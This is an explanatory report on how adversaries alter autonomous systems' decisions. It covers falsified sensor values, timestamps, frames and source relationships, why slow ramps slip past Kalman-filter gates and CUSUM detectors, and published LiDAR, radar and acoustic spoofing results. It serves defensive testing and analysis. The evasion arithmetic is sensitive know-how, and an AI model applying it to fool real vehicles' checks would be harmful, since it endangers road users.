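# How an adversary can alter an autonomous system's decisions by changing information, its timing or location, or the relationships between its sources

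## How sensor data become a decision, and what an adversary can change

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, delivery drones, uncrewed boats and planetary rovers fit this description to some degree. Their decision-making software depends on information from outside it, such as camera images, radar echoes, satellite navigation signals, stored maps, and messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. A *source* is anything that supplies such information, and a *report* is one item of it.

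An adversary may not need to break into an autonomous system's software, which is often hard, to make the system do the wrong thing. If a car overestimates the distance to a stopped lorry, correct software will brake too late. SPARTA, The Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, includes this kind of attack under *spoofing*, which means supplying a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. According to its entry, forged time tags, measurements or navigation signals that pass basic sanity checks can trigger mode changes and actuator commands "without touching flight code".

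An adversary can change a system's decision by three *routes*. It can falsify the value in a report, make a correct value appear to come from a different time or place, or cause errors in how the system matches, weighs and trusts different reports. Following a report after it arrives helps show how these routes differ.

### From an echo to the brakes

Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, start from the "OODA loop", John Boyd's description of how people handle complex tasks by observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They define a system as autonomous if it runs a nontrivial loop of its own, especially in the orienting and deciding. They divide the machine's version into three steps. Perception gathers data and builds a *world model*, the system's current estimate of its own state and of the objects around it. Reasoning extrapolates from the model to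 events, intentions and things no sensor has detected. Selection identifies the available courses of action and picks one. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a false report near the start can affect the choice of action even when every step works correctly.

A car approaches a lorry standing in its lane, and the car's radar picks up an echo at 45 m. The radar measures that distance from its own position, so the software has to convert it into a frame of reference that all the sensors share. To do this, it needs to know where on the car the radar is mounted and which way it points. Aligning the sensors correctly is called sensor registration, and Kalandros, Trailović and colleagues list it among the problems specific to tracking moving objects in *Tutorial on Multisensor Management and Fusion Algorithms for Target Tracking*.

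*Data association* is the problem of deciding which report belongs to which object already being tracked. An echo may come from the lorry being tracked, from a sign beside it, or from nothing of interest. A simple method assumes that one echo, such as the one nearest the lorry's expected position, came from the lorry. Bar-Shalom's *Target Tracking and Data Fusion* points out that a standard filter of this kind doesn't account for the possibility that it picked the wrong echo. The book presents an alternative that gives every echo in the plausible region a probability of having come from the tracked object, then updates with the weighted combination. If an echo at 45 m gets a probability of 0.7 and another at 47 m gets 0.3, the filter uses 45.6 m. This reduces the damage from a wrong pick, but it also lets a planted echo influence the result even when the true one is present.

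*Sensor fusion* then combines information about the lorry from the radar, the camera and any other sources into one estimate, which goes into the world model. A planner compares the estimate with the car's speed and schedules braking, and a controller turns the plan into brake pressure. The braking changes what the radar measures next, so a *closed-loop test*, in which the system's actions affect its later sensor readings, can give different results from a test on recorded data.

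Real vehicles don't always keep these stages apart. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual modules as perception, localization (working out where the vehicle is), planning and control, and adds a fifth category, end-to-end, in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. An end-to-end car may contain no number that represents the distance to the lorry. Its inputs still come from some source, at some time and place, so an adversary can falsify the same things. But an engineer has fewer intermediate results to check, and Tate and Sparrow already thought it essentially impossible to trace how the output of nested learned components relates to the input.

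### The Kalman filter, the innovation and the gate

Many of the numbers in a world model come from some version of the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts a state, compares the prediction with a new reading and corrects it by a weighted share of the difference. Suppose the last estimate put the lorry 47 m away, the car is doing 20 m/s, and the next reading comes a tenth of a second later. The prediction is 45 m. The radar reads 46 m. The difference between the reading and the predicted reading is the *innovation*, and OpenIMU's *Innovation / Measurement Error*, part of the documentation for an open navigation sensor, defines it in one line:

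innovation = z − h

where z is the measurement and h is the measurement that the predicted state implies. Here it is 1 m. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way:

new estimate = prediction + K × innovation

In this one-number case the weight K equals P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the sensor. If both are 1 m², K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 45.5 m. If R is much smaller than P, K is close to 1 and the estimate follows the sensor almost completely.

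P and R are assumptions about errors. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, written for an open-source autopilot, explains that the size of the correction depends on the assumed ratio between the error in the states and the error in the measurements. The filter therefore gives a false reading whatever weight the engineers meant for the sensor's true readings. In ArduPilot's filter, a position reading from GPS, one of the global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) that supply position and time, corrects the estimates of position, velocity, the aircraft's angles and the bias in its gyroscopes. An adversary who controls the position reading therefore has some influence over all these estimates.

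An adversary can make a correct reading look wrong by changing only its time stamp, because the filter uses time stamps to predict what the reading should be. *Secure Filtering against Spatio-Temporal False Data Attacks under Asynchronous Sampling* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) deals with sensors that send readings at irregular times, so its filter uses the gap between time stamps to work out how far ahead to predict the state. In the lorry example, a false stamp that makes the gap 0.6 s instead of 0.1 s changes the predicted distance from 45 m to 35 m, so a correct reading of 45 m appears to be 10 m off.

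To keep wild readings out, most such filters have a *gate*, a limit beyond which the filter rejects a reading as implausible or as belonging to another object. A common form accepts a reading only if

|innovation| ≤ g × √(P + R)

where g is a chosen number of standard deviations. The source code of PX4, another open-source autopilot, stores its gates in just this way, as a count of standard deviations. With P and R at 1 m² and g at 3, the gate is 4.2 m wide on either side of the prediction. A reading of 55 m against a prediction of 45 m fails. A reading of 49 m passes and drags the estimate 2 m in the wrong direction.

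ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes a test ratio that the autopilot logs for each sensor. The filter uses a measurement when the ratio is below 1 and rejects the sensor's data when it is above 1. With good sensors, the ratio typically stays under 0.3 in flight. An adversary can exploit this margin by making a reading drift slowly, so that the error grows while the ratio stays below 1.

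A gate checks each new reading against a prediction built from earlier readings. If false data have already pulled the estimate to 55 m while the lorry is at 45 m, the next true reading has an innovation of −10 m, so the filter rejects it and does not correct the error.

The gate also biases the data engineers use to check the filter. They usually test whether innovations are about as large as theory predicts, but the gate has already discarded the largest. For normally distributed errors, a gate at two standard deviations leaves accepted innovations with about 77% of the original variance, and a gate at three leaves about 97%. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) characterizes this bias for gating and for choosing one measurement among several; earlier analyses had mostly examined detection and association accuracy. An alarm tuned on accepted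 innovations has the wrong baseline unless engineers correct for this bias.

How much additional sensors help depends on how the system uses them. According to PX4's documentation, a system that picks one working sensor before the data reach the filter is protected against data loss but not against a sensor too inaccurate for the filter and control loops to handle. PX4 can instead run several filters at once on different combinations of sensors and select the one whose data are most consistent. This covers more kinds of error, but it still measures consistency and cannot directly check whether the data are correct.

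### Reports and routes

A sensor report has four parts that matter to these attacks: a source, a value, a time and a place. ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robots, attaches a standard *Header* to sensor data that contains a time stamp, in seconds and nanoseconds, and the name of the data's coordinate frame. The header has no field for the sender, which the receiving program normally infers from the channel. Li and colleagues define a measurement as a triple of sensor index, time stamp and value, which identifies the source but not the place.

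The content route changes the value. The lorry is 45 m away and the report gives 55 m.

An adversary can leave a reported value unchanged but alter the time or place it applies to. A range of 55 m may have been correct half a second ago, and a hazard message may be correct for a different junction. Coordinates have meaning only relative to a frame, and frames move. In ROS, a separate message gives the shift and rotation from one frame to another at a stated time. If that transform is false, every report converted with it is assigned the wrong position, even though the report's own value and time stamp are unchanged.

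An adversary can change the relationships between sources by altering which object a report is assigned to, how much weight it carries, whether the system trusts its source, or how many independent sources appear to support a claim. For example, five messages reporting a blocked road are strong evidence if they come from five vehicles, but not if one transmitter sends them under five names, even if the text is the same.

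An adversary can use deletion or insertion in any of these routes, so neither needs a route of its own. *Jamming*, which drowns out a signal so that the receiver loses it, is a deletion, and its effect depends on what remains. Deleting the newest range may leave the system using an older one, which is an error of time. Deleting one of three sources lets the other two decide the vote. Deleting the only echo from the lorry leaves the road empty in the world model. An inserted report can be a phantom object, a replayed message that was once true, or an extra vote for something false.

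### The same late braking by four means

Different interferences can lead to the same outcome, so the outcome reveals little about which one occurred. In this example, a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Ignoring reaction delays, it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. Its software starts braking when the estimated range to an obstacle falls to 45 m, which leaves a margin of 5 m. The table gives four interferences, two of them classed under time or place, that each make the estimate 10 m too long.

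| Route | What the adversary does | What stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Makes the range reading 10 m too long | Its time, place and source |
| Time | Makes a range reading 0.5 s old pass as current | The value, at the moment of measurement |
| Place | Shifts the car's estimate of its own position 10 m back, when the obstacle is known from a map | The obstacle's position on the map |
| Relationships | Adds two forged reports of 55 m to one true report of 45 m, where the middle value wins | The true report |

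In all four cases, the car starts braking when the estimated gap reaches 45 m, but the true gap is then 35 m. The square of the speed at impact is 400 − 2 × 5 × 35 = 50, so the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

The car collides only if the error exceeds the 5 m margin. For a larger error of e metres, the impact speed is √(2 × 5 × (e − 5)) m/s. An error one metre past the margin causes an impact at 3.2 m/s, nearly half the 7.1 m/s caused by an error five metres past it.

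The error also has to last. If the radar delivers ten readings a second, the car covers 2 m between them, so a single false reading at the critical moment delays braking only until the next true one, at 43 m, and the car still stops 3 m short. To delay braking until 35 m, the adversary has to keep the readings false for half a second. A sudden jump of 10 m would also fail the 4.2 m gate worked out above. A range that is false from the first detection has a better chance of passing, because there is no earlier track to compare it with. A constant delay also has a better chance, because at steady speed, ranges that are all half a second old are consistent with one another.

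The four cases have different effects when conditions change. A 0.5 s delay adds 10 m of travel only at 20 m/s. With the same 5 m margin, a car travelling at 10 m/s uses up the margin and stops just at the obstacle, while a car travelling at 30 m/s hits it at 10 m/s. The 10 m range error gives the same 7 m/s impact at all three speeds. The shifted position affects every mapped object at once but does not change the range of a lorry that only the radar has detected. The effect of the forged votes depends on the fusion rule. If the system averages the three reports instead of taking the middle one, the error drops to 6.7 m and the impact speed to about 4 m/s, unless the adversary also deletes the true report, which restores the full 10 m error. A single forged report among three would shift an average but have no effect under the middle-value rule.

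The main reason to distinguish the routes is that they need different repairs. A second, independent range sensor exposes the false reading, but if its data arrive over the same delayed link, they will match the stale one. A cryptographic signature can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't help when an uncompromised sensor has measured a false echo or when an authentic message arrives late. SPARTA similarly warns that authenticating a satellite navigation message may leave the ranging signal unauthenticated and may not stop every form of replay. The system needs some way to count independent sources instead of messages to counter the two forged votes.

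### How published schemes divide the subject

This report groups the evidence by whether an adversary changes content, time or place, or relationships. No established standard uses this grouping, and other work divides the subject differently, usually because it addresses a different question.

The attack model of Li and colleagues is the most similar, since it also starts from the parts of a report. An adversary who has corrupted a sensor can replace the value in one of its triples (false-data injection), replace the time stamp, remove the triple (denial of service), or add a false one. Because the model is precise, Li and colleagues can prove that their estimator's error stays within a bound that does not depend on the attack, provided that at most p sensors are corrupt and the system would remain observable after losing any 2p of them.

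The model doesn't include changes of place. The triple includes the sensor index, but none of the four manipulations changes it. An adversary could get the same effect by deleting a triple from one sensor and generating one for another, but only if both sensors were already corrupt. Data association doesn't arise either, because every sensor measures a known part of one shared state. That assumption suits the power network used to demonstrate the method much better than it suits a road full of similar-looking cars.

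SPARTA classifies attacks mainly by what the adversary imitates, and its spoofing entry has four sub-techniques. SPARTA's *Spoofing* (2022) describes time spoofing as feeding the spacecraft correct-looking but false time data, so that scheduled routines run early, late or not at all and estimation windows no longer line up. Sensor-data spoofing changes the content of the data. SPARTA distinguishes small steady biases, which can drive a filter to a wrong state, from step changes, which can trigger a fault response. Bus-traffic spoofing forges messages on the spacecraft's internal network. In its most thorough form, according to SPARTA, the adversary silences the genuine component and publishes messages under its identifiers at the expected intervals. This combines deletion with insertion and changes which source is behind a given name. The fourth sub-technique is the spoofing of external position,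 navigation and timing signals.

These categories overlap by design. GNSS appears as a target of sensor-data spoofing, as a possible false clock under time spoofing, and as a navigation signal. The catalogue is wider than the three routes in one respect, because forged bus traffic includes commands, such as one to flip a power switch, that give the spacecraft no information about the world. It has no separate category for errors in matching a report to an object or in weighting a report.

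*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Siena, classifies attacks by the adversary's position in a network whose sensors send their decisions to a fusion centre. The adversary can be between the phenomenon and the sensors, where it alters the observations; in the sensors themselves; or on the links that carry their reports. Its position limits what it knows. An adversary on a link, for example, can flip a report without access to the observation behind it. But attacks from all three positions may give the fusion centre the same false report, and the classification does not distinguish a false value from an old one.

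In some networks there is no fusion centre, and the sensors agree on a weighted average among themselves. Kallas describes two attacks on such a network in one formula. The attacker either adds an offset to a sensor's initial measurement, which changes the information, or replaces the sensor's weight, which changes its relationship to the other sensors. With equal weights, if two of 20 sensors each add 27 units, the average moves by 2.7 units. In one of Kallas's simulations, an offset of 27 was enough to make the network reach the wrong conclusion.

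Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues study how attacks affect the vehicle. From 9,748 papers found in a database search, they selected 21 that report both an attack on a deep-learning model and a resulting failure of the whole system. Their twelve categories are the application domain, the model under attack, the system under attack, the scenario, the attacked target, the attacker's capability, the attack type, the attacker's knowledge, the specificity of the attack or error, the specificity of the failure, the model-level result and the system-level result. Of the schemes discussed here, theirs records most fully what an attacker must know and be able to do, and how a misreading leads to a crash. However, it has no category for the property of the input that the attacker changes.

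Their selection rules excluded attacks on sensor hardware that involve no deep-learning model, attacks on network functions, and experiments run only on a dataset. If a type of attack is missing from the 21 papers, that is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't work. The evidence is especially weak for late messages and false clocks, which mostly belong to the excluded groups.

Some attacks fall under two routes. One of the 21, SlowTrack by Ma and colleagues, alters the content of camera images to insert fake bounding boxes (the rectangles that mark detected objects), which give the perception software more to process and slow it down. The car then crashes because its information is late. The taxonomy's summary reports a crash rate of 95%. False satellite navigation signals also fall under two routes, because a single signal supplies both position and time. SPARTA describes these spoofed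 signals as encoding a crafted trajectory or epoch.

*Taxonomy for Description of Cross-Domain Attacks on CPS* (Yampolskiy, Horvath and colleagues, 2013) helps to classify such cases. It describes attacks on cyber-physical systems (CPS), machines in which software controls physical equipment, along six dimensions. It separates the element that the adversary manipulates from the victim element, which changes only because it interacts with the first, and the manipulation from the means of carrying it out. A single manipulation can have several impacts on several victims. In these terms, SlowTrack manipulates an image, and its victims are the perception timing and then the driving. On this basis, a workable rule for the three routes is to file an attack under the property that the adversary changed first and record any other property that goes wrong as a result. Both entries are useful because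 a test that checks only image accuracy would miss SlowTrack's effect, as would a test that only injects delays into the data link.

None of the five schemes has a separate category for errors in how a system matches reports to objects or decides which source to distrust, although Kallas's altered weights come close. These errors form the part of the three-way division that draws least on earlier classifications and is most open to revision.

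### Where the subject stops

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish two main ways to attack a learned model. In *evasion*, the attacker manipulates the input while the finished model is in use. In *poisoning*, the attacker adds malicious examples to the training data so that a trigger later produces the wrong output. This report covers only evasion and its counterparts in systems that don't learn, such as feeding a false range to an ordinary Kalman filter. Crashes caused by poisoned training data or altered program code can look the same, but those are different problems with different defences.

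This report covers attacks that change the information reaching the software that fuses sensor data and makes decisions, but not attacks that change the software itself. One of the 21 papers, by Jha and colleagues, describes malware that adds noise to the outputs of a car's own detection, tracking and fusion software. That attack is out of scope because it changes the program. An attack through a neighbouring vehicle that an adversary has taken over is in scope, because the car receives a false report and its own code is unchanged. A compromised sensor is in scope for the same reason, even if the adversary changed the sensor's firmware.

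Ordinary faults resemble attacks but aren't deliberate. Clocks drift, radars get knocked out of alignment, and Kallas lists sensors that send wrong reports because of a software or hardware problem alongside those whose reports are deliberately false. A single false report may look the same in both cases, and many of the same checks catch both. But an attacker can choose the half-second when the lorry is between 45 and 35 m away, and can make two sensors report the same wrong number, which independent faults rarely do.

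## False readings that pass a system's plausibility checks

An adversary who changes only the value in a report has to get the false number into the system and keep it close to what the system predicts. The difficulty of getting it in depends on the sensor. Keeping it close is mostly arithmetic, because a check that rejects a sudden 10 m error can accept the same error if the adversary adds it in small steps.

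### Where the false value enters

A false value can enter before the sensor, inside it or on the link after it, the three positions that Kallas distinguishes. *Attack Detection in Sensor Network Target Localization Systems with Quantized Data* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies sensors that estimate their distance to a target from the strength of its signal. In this setting, an attack at any of the three points produces a wrong distance for the attacked sensor, but each attack requires different access and calls for a different defence.

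A LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses. Light takes about 67 nanoseconds to travel 10 m and back, so a false pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the true echo makes the object appear 10 m too far away, if the receiver accepts the false pulse instead of the echo. To place false points precisely, the adversary must know where the LiDAR is pointing at each instant. Many recent models vary their pulse timing at random, which makes this close to impossible. Hiding an object takes less precision, because the adversary can flood the receiver with pulses until the object's points scatter.

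Some LiDARs also give their pulses a "fingerprint" so that the receiver can recognise them. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, explain that manufacturers probably encode it in the interval between two pulses, so an attacker who floods the sensor with pulses will sometimes match it by chance. A more complex pattern would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

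Mirrors can create false LiDAR readings that would pass a fingerprint check on the source of each pulse, because the echoes come from the LiDAR's own pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a flat mirror hid a traffic cone from an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR, and an angled one turned the reflection of a roadside structure into a phantom obstacle. The test car was moving at less than 8 km/h.

Radar attacks imitate the radar's own waveform. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), reports that they can add a false object, hide a real one, or change an object's apparent position or angle. The false signal weakens with distance, and hiding an object requires a signal strong enough to saturate the receiver. Changing an object's position convincingly requires an unbroken sequence of false signals, and changing its angle requires precise control.

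Accelerometers and gyroscopes contain tiny mechanical parts that sound can shake. *Siren Song* (2025), on headsets for virtual and augmented reality, gives the usual model:

measured acceleration = true acceleration + attenuation × acoustic acceleration

The acoustic term oscillates, so it should average out over time, but it can become a steady error in two ways. If the sensor samples too slowly for the frequency of the sound, the samples can produce a false signal that is constant or changes slowly. The sound can also overwhelm the amplifier, which adds a constant offset to its output.

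Spoofing a LiDAR with a laser requires precise aiming, exact timing and continuous contact with a moving target. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware hidden in the LiDAR itself, which avoids these difficulties. An adversary can also insert false data just after the sensor. MITRE's *Sensor Data*, a catalogue entry on spacecraft, includes crafted packets fed into the gateway that collects sensor readings, and notes that quality flags computed later inherit the error.

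### Bias, scaling, ramp and jump

A constant bias adds the same amount to every reading, while scaling multiplies every reading by the same factor. A ramp adds an error that grows over time, and a jump adds the whole error at once. The categories overlap at the start of an attack, since a constant bias that begins while the system is already tracking an object starts with a jump.

Each shape of error leaves different evidence. Suppose a car is closing on a stopped lorry at 20 m/s, and its radar, like many, measures the closing speed from the frequency shift of the echo. With a constant bias of 10 m, the reported range still falls at 20 m/s, which matches the measured speed. Scaling the range by 1.2 makes it fall at 24 m/s, and the error shrinks from 10 m at a true distance of 50 m to 2 m at 10 m. A ramp that grows by 0.2 m every tenth of a second makes the range fall at 18 m/s. Comparing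 the rate at which the range falls with the measured speed could therefore expose the scaling and perhaps the ramp, but not the bias.

### Why a gate lets a slow ramp through

Take a filter with a fixed gain of 0.2, which means that it corrects its prediction by a fifth of each innovation. Its innovations normally have a standard deviation of 1 m, and its gate is 3 m. The adversary adds an offset that grows by 0.2 m at each reading. Leaving out the noise, each correction removes a fifth of the gap between the false reading and the prediction, and the next reading widens the gap by 0.2 m:

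next shift = (1 − gain) × current shift + growth per step

Here the shift is the amount that the attack adds to the innovation. It starts at 0.2 m and goes to 0.36 m, then 0.49 m, and reaches 0.89 m at the tenth reading. It levels off when each correction removes as much as the adversary adds, which is when gain × shift = growth. So

final shift = growth per step / gain = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 m

After 50 readings the false offset is 10 m, but the innovation has shifted by only 1 m because the prediction has moved with the false readings. The corrected estimate trails the false readings by (1 − 0.2) × 1 m, or 0.8 m, so it is wrong by 9.2 m.

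With normally distributed noise, the gate rejects 0.3% of readings when there is no attack and 2.3% when the attack shifts the innovation by 1 m. At that rate, it rejects about one reading during the 50-step attack, which an engineer could easily dismiss as a glitch. A 10 m jump produces an innovation of about 10 m, so the gate rejects the reading immediately.

The gate limits how fast the adversary can change the false signal. A ramp of 0.6 m per reading would bring the shift in the innovation up to 3 m, where the gate rejects about half the readings. Each rejection leaves the estimate further behind the false signal, so more rejections follow and the attack fails. Below that speed, the gate puts no limit on the eventual error. If an engineer lowered the gain to 0.05, the 0.2 m ramp would push the shift towards 4 m and fail. But a ramp of 0.05 m per reading would again shift the innovation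 by only 1 m, and the adversary would need four times as long. The filter would also respond more slowly when a lorry actually braked.

This example makes the attack easier to detect than it would be against most tracking filters, which estimate speed as well as position. Such a filter treats a steady ramp as motion, so the shift fades towards zero and, at ten readings a second, the filter's estimate of closing speed ends up wrong by 2 m/s.

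*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports the same relationship between speed and gate in LiDAR localization. The attacked software works out a vehicle's movement by pairing points in successive scans, and it discards pairs that are farther apart than a set limit (the gate). In simulation, a false wall did the most damage when it moved at 9.8 m/s with a 1 m limit, and at 4.9 m/s with a 0.5 m limit. At ten scans a second, the wall moved 0.98 m and 0.49 m between scans, just inside each limit. Halving the limit halved the most damaging speed but didn't stop the attack.

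### Attacks on real sensors

The earlier demonstrations of physical LiDAR spoofing that Sato and colleagues list worked from at most 15 m away, on targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. Their own roadside equipment aimed at a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 m away. It hid objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 m away, which they give as the braking distance at that speed. Stopping within 20 m from 60 km/h requires braking at nearly 7 m/s² with no reaction delay. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² would still be moving at almost 9 m/s at impact.

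The attack succeeded every time against LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting, but only until the car was 40 m from the object. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 28 m to stop, so it can avoid the collision if it detects the object and reacts within about 0.7 seconds. Fingerprinting gained the car 20 m, which could determine whether it stops in time.

These high-speed runs measured sensing, while the crash occurred in a separate test, where a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware failed to detect a car-sized object in front of it. According to the project page, that vehicle carried a VLP-32c LiDAR and drove at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. Together, the tests make a high-speed crash plausible, but neither demonstrated one.

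Nagata and colleagues attacked a VLP-16 LiDAR indoors and reported a success rate of nearly 100% against three localization programs (KISS-ICP, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM), counting an error of 3 m or more as a success. They processed each recording 100 times with different random seeds, so the rate shows that the programs fail consistently on those recordings. This is weaker evidence than 100 separate physical attacks would provide. In their simulations on outdoor data, the moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall.

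One recommended defence against false objects is to use LiDARs with random timing or similar features. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that neither random timing nor fingerprinting is sufficient, but this doesn't contradict the recommendation because the paper concerns attacks that hide real objects.

In an attack on motion sensors, *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the stabilized camera mount of a commercial drone. Earlier acoustic attacks on cameras mostly caused blur or shaking, but this one pushed the camera steadily in a chosen direction, so that the tracking software lost its target or switched to another. Surveys differ on the range of such attacks. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) rated attacks on motion sensors as workable from more than 5 m away, though noticeable to the victim. The 2025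 survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that they need close proximity and precise alignment, and that the sensor's mounting, damping and shielding affect them.

### Adding up small deviations

A gate examines one innovation at a time, so it misses a small shift that always points the same way. A cumulative test adds the innovations up. The best-known version, called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

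new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + innovation − allowance)

The detector raises an alarm when its running total passes a threshold. A second total tracks errors in the other direction. With an allowance of 0.5 m subtracted at each reading, ordinary innovations tend to bring the total back to zero, while a 1 m shift raises it by an average of 0.5 m per reading.

The table shows one such total applied to the 0.2 m ramp above, at ten readings a second. The figures come from a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed innovations.

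| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Reading at which the alarm fires | Error in the estimate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.6 minutes | about 17 | 2.6 m |
| 10 m | 4 hours | about 27 | 4.6 m |
| 15 m | 24 days | about 37 | 6.6 m |

Each 5 m increase in the threshold makes false alarms about 150 times rarer but delays detection by a second. If the car has a 5 m braking margin, the middle setting gives a warning just in time.

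The adversary can respond by making the false readings drift more slowly. A ramp of 0.1 m per reading shifts the innovation by 0.5 m, which the allowance cancels, so the total has no upward trend. The error passes the 5 m margin after only 54 readings, but with the 10 m threshold the alarm takes roughly 130 readings on average, by which time the estimate is wrong by more than 12 m. The car is protected mainly because encounters on the road are short, and at 20 m/s it travels 108 m during 54 readings. A fixed installation lacks this protection because an adversary can wait for weeks.

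In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues tested this slower kind of attack on hourly data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. They inserted false counts into recordings from 2023 and 2024 and compared 14 detectors, each set to flag 1.1% of attack-free hours. The attacks altered five counters, each independently of the others. In one attack, the error grew to full size over 30 days. Another multiplied the counts by 0.8.

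The detectors failed to detect 2–14% of the scaling attacks within a week, with median delays of 13 to 38 hours. They missed 26–53% of the ramps, with median delays of 79 to 131 hours. CUSUM, one of the weaker methods, missed 12% of the scaling attacks and 48% of the ramps, with median delays of 35 and 124 hours.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call the ramp "effectively invisible" within a week, although the detectors flagged between 47% and 74% of ramps. Some of those detections may be luck. The delay is measured from the start of the attack to the first alarm, whatever caused it, and a detector that flags 1.1% of hours raises nearly two false alarms a week. If false alarms occurred independently, 84% of weeks would contain at least one, and the median wait for it would be 63 hours. No detector did that well on the ramp. Real false alarms probably come in clusters, which lowers the share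 of weeks that contain one, but it's still unclear how many of the detections the ramps caused. The scaling results are more convincing, because every detector beat both chance figures.

The same data show that false-alarm rates can differ greatly from their theoretical values. A threshold of three standard deviations would flag 0.3% of hours if the errors were normally distributed, but it flagged 4.7%. A threshold of five flagged 0.6% overall, but the rate varied from 0.1% to 1.9% as conditions changed. When the pandemic emptied the streets, the five-deviation threshold flagged 83% of hours in the first month, although the data contained no attack. A threshold that kept adjusting to recent data flagged 42% that month and 6% over the whole period, but a threshold that adapts to real change may also adapt to a slow attack.

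### Physical limits and independent sensors

A physical model can rule out readings that the world couldn't produce. In Melbourne, people who walk into a junction have to walk out again, unless they use a building entrance, a transit stop or a car park. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues added this rule to their detector, the worst attack they could find through a single counter misplaced 4.3% of the city's pedestrian traffic, down from 9.4%. The rule also increased ordinary prediction error by 1.5%. It helped much less when the adversary controlled many counters and could make their readings agree.

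Such models are less help against the ramp on the lorry's range, because the false readings describe a lorry creeping forward at 2 m/s, which lorries often do.

A sensor can also check the physical properties of its own signal. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype LiDAR that looks for a fingerprint in the strength of its returning pulses and in a second property. With a pedestrian 40 m away and a spoofer running, 73% of measurements were correct with the strength check and none were correct without it. When there was no attack, all measurements were correct with or without the check. The experimenters scanned the scene twice and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards, so the figures don't include any delay the check would cause in a moving car.

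Independent sensors can expose a false reading that is physically possible. Nagata and colleagues compared the LiDAR's estimate of movement with one from inertial sensors, which laser light doesn't affect, and switched to the inertial estimate when the two disagreed. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the spoofing errors, but the simulated attacks caused large, abrupt errors. Nagata and colleagues also cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 m can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. If an error grew to 0.29 m over five seconds, the two speed estimates would differ by only 0.06 m/s, which a threshold chosen to catch abrupt errors could easily miss.

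The 2017 method by Zhang and colleagues uses two well-protected sensors to check the others. Each sensor's estimated distance to the target defines a circle around that sensor. The method widens the two protected sensors' circles into rings and flags any other sensor whose circle misses the area where the rings overlap. False alarms and missed attacks become exponentially rarer as readings accumulate, but collecting readings takes time. The proof also assumes that nobody can tamper with the protected pair.

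Combining sensors also makes attack success rates hard to interpret, because a camera may still detect an object that a laser has hidden from the LiDAR. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. Most published success rates therefore describe attacks on one sensor, and the rate against a complete vehicle could be much lower.

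### Testing for false values

The example filter rejects jumps of 5, 10 and 20 m, so it would do well on a test that varies only the size of the error. The test also has to vary how fast the error grows and how long it lasts. For a filter with a fixed gain, a useful starting speed is gain × gate, which is 0.6 m per reading in the example, and later runs should be slower. Each run has to last long enough for the error to matter. The error uses up a 5 m margin in 29 readings at 0.2 m per reading, 54 at 0.1 m and 104 at 0.05 m. Attack-free runs of the same length show how often the alarm fires without an attack, and interpreting the Melbourne ramps requires that comparison.

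The test should also record when the alarm fires relative to the decision it is meant to protect. Suppose the 0.2 m ramp begins when the car is 136 m from the lorry and travelling at 20 m/s. Without the attack, the car would start braking 45 m from the lorry, after about 4.5 seconds. With the attack, it starts at about 36 m, after 5 seconds, but it has to start by 40 m, at 4.8 seconds, to stop in time. If the alarm triggers braking at 4.7 seconds, the car stops 2 m short of the lorry, but if it triggers braking at 4.9 seconds, the car hits the lorry at about 4.5 m/s. Both runs would count as successful detections if the test recorded only whether the alarm fired.

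## Objects, images and text that a perception model misreads

The lasers and sound in the previous section falsified the sensor's measurement. An adversary can instead change the scene itself, with a sticker, a projected picture or a printed notice, so that the learned model misinterprets an accurate image and the system's world model ends up wrong. Checks on the sensor don't help here, because the camera is recording the scene correctly.

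### How a pattern changes a label

A detector receives an image as a grid of pixel brightness values. It passes these values through many layers of weighted sums, with weights set during training, and produces candidate boxes. Each box has a score for every class, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", and the software keeps the boxes whose scores pass a threshold. LiDAR detectors work similarly on points in space, often after grouping them into small cells.

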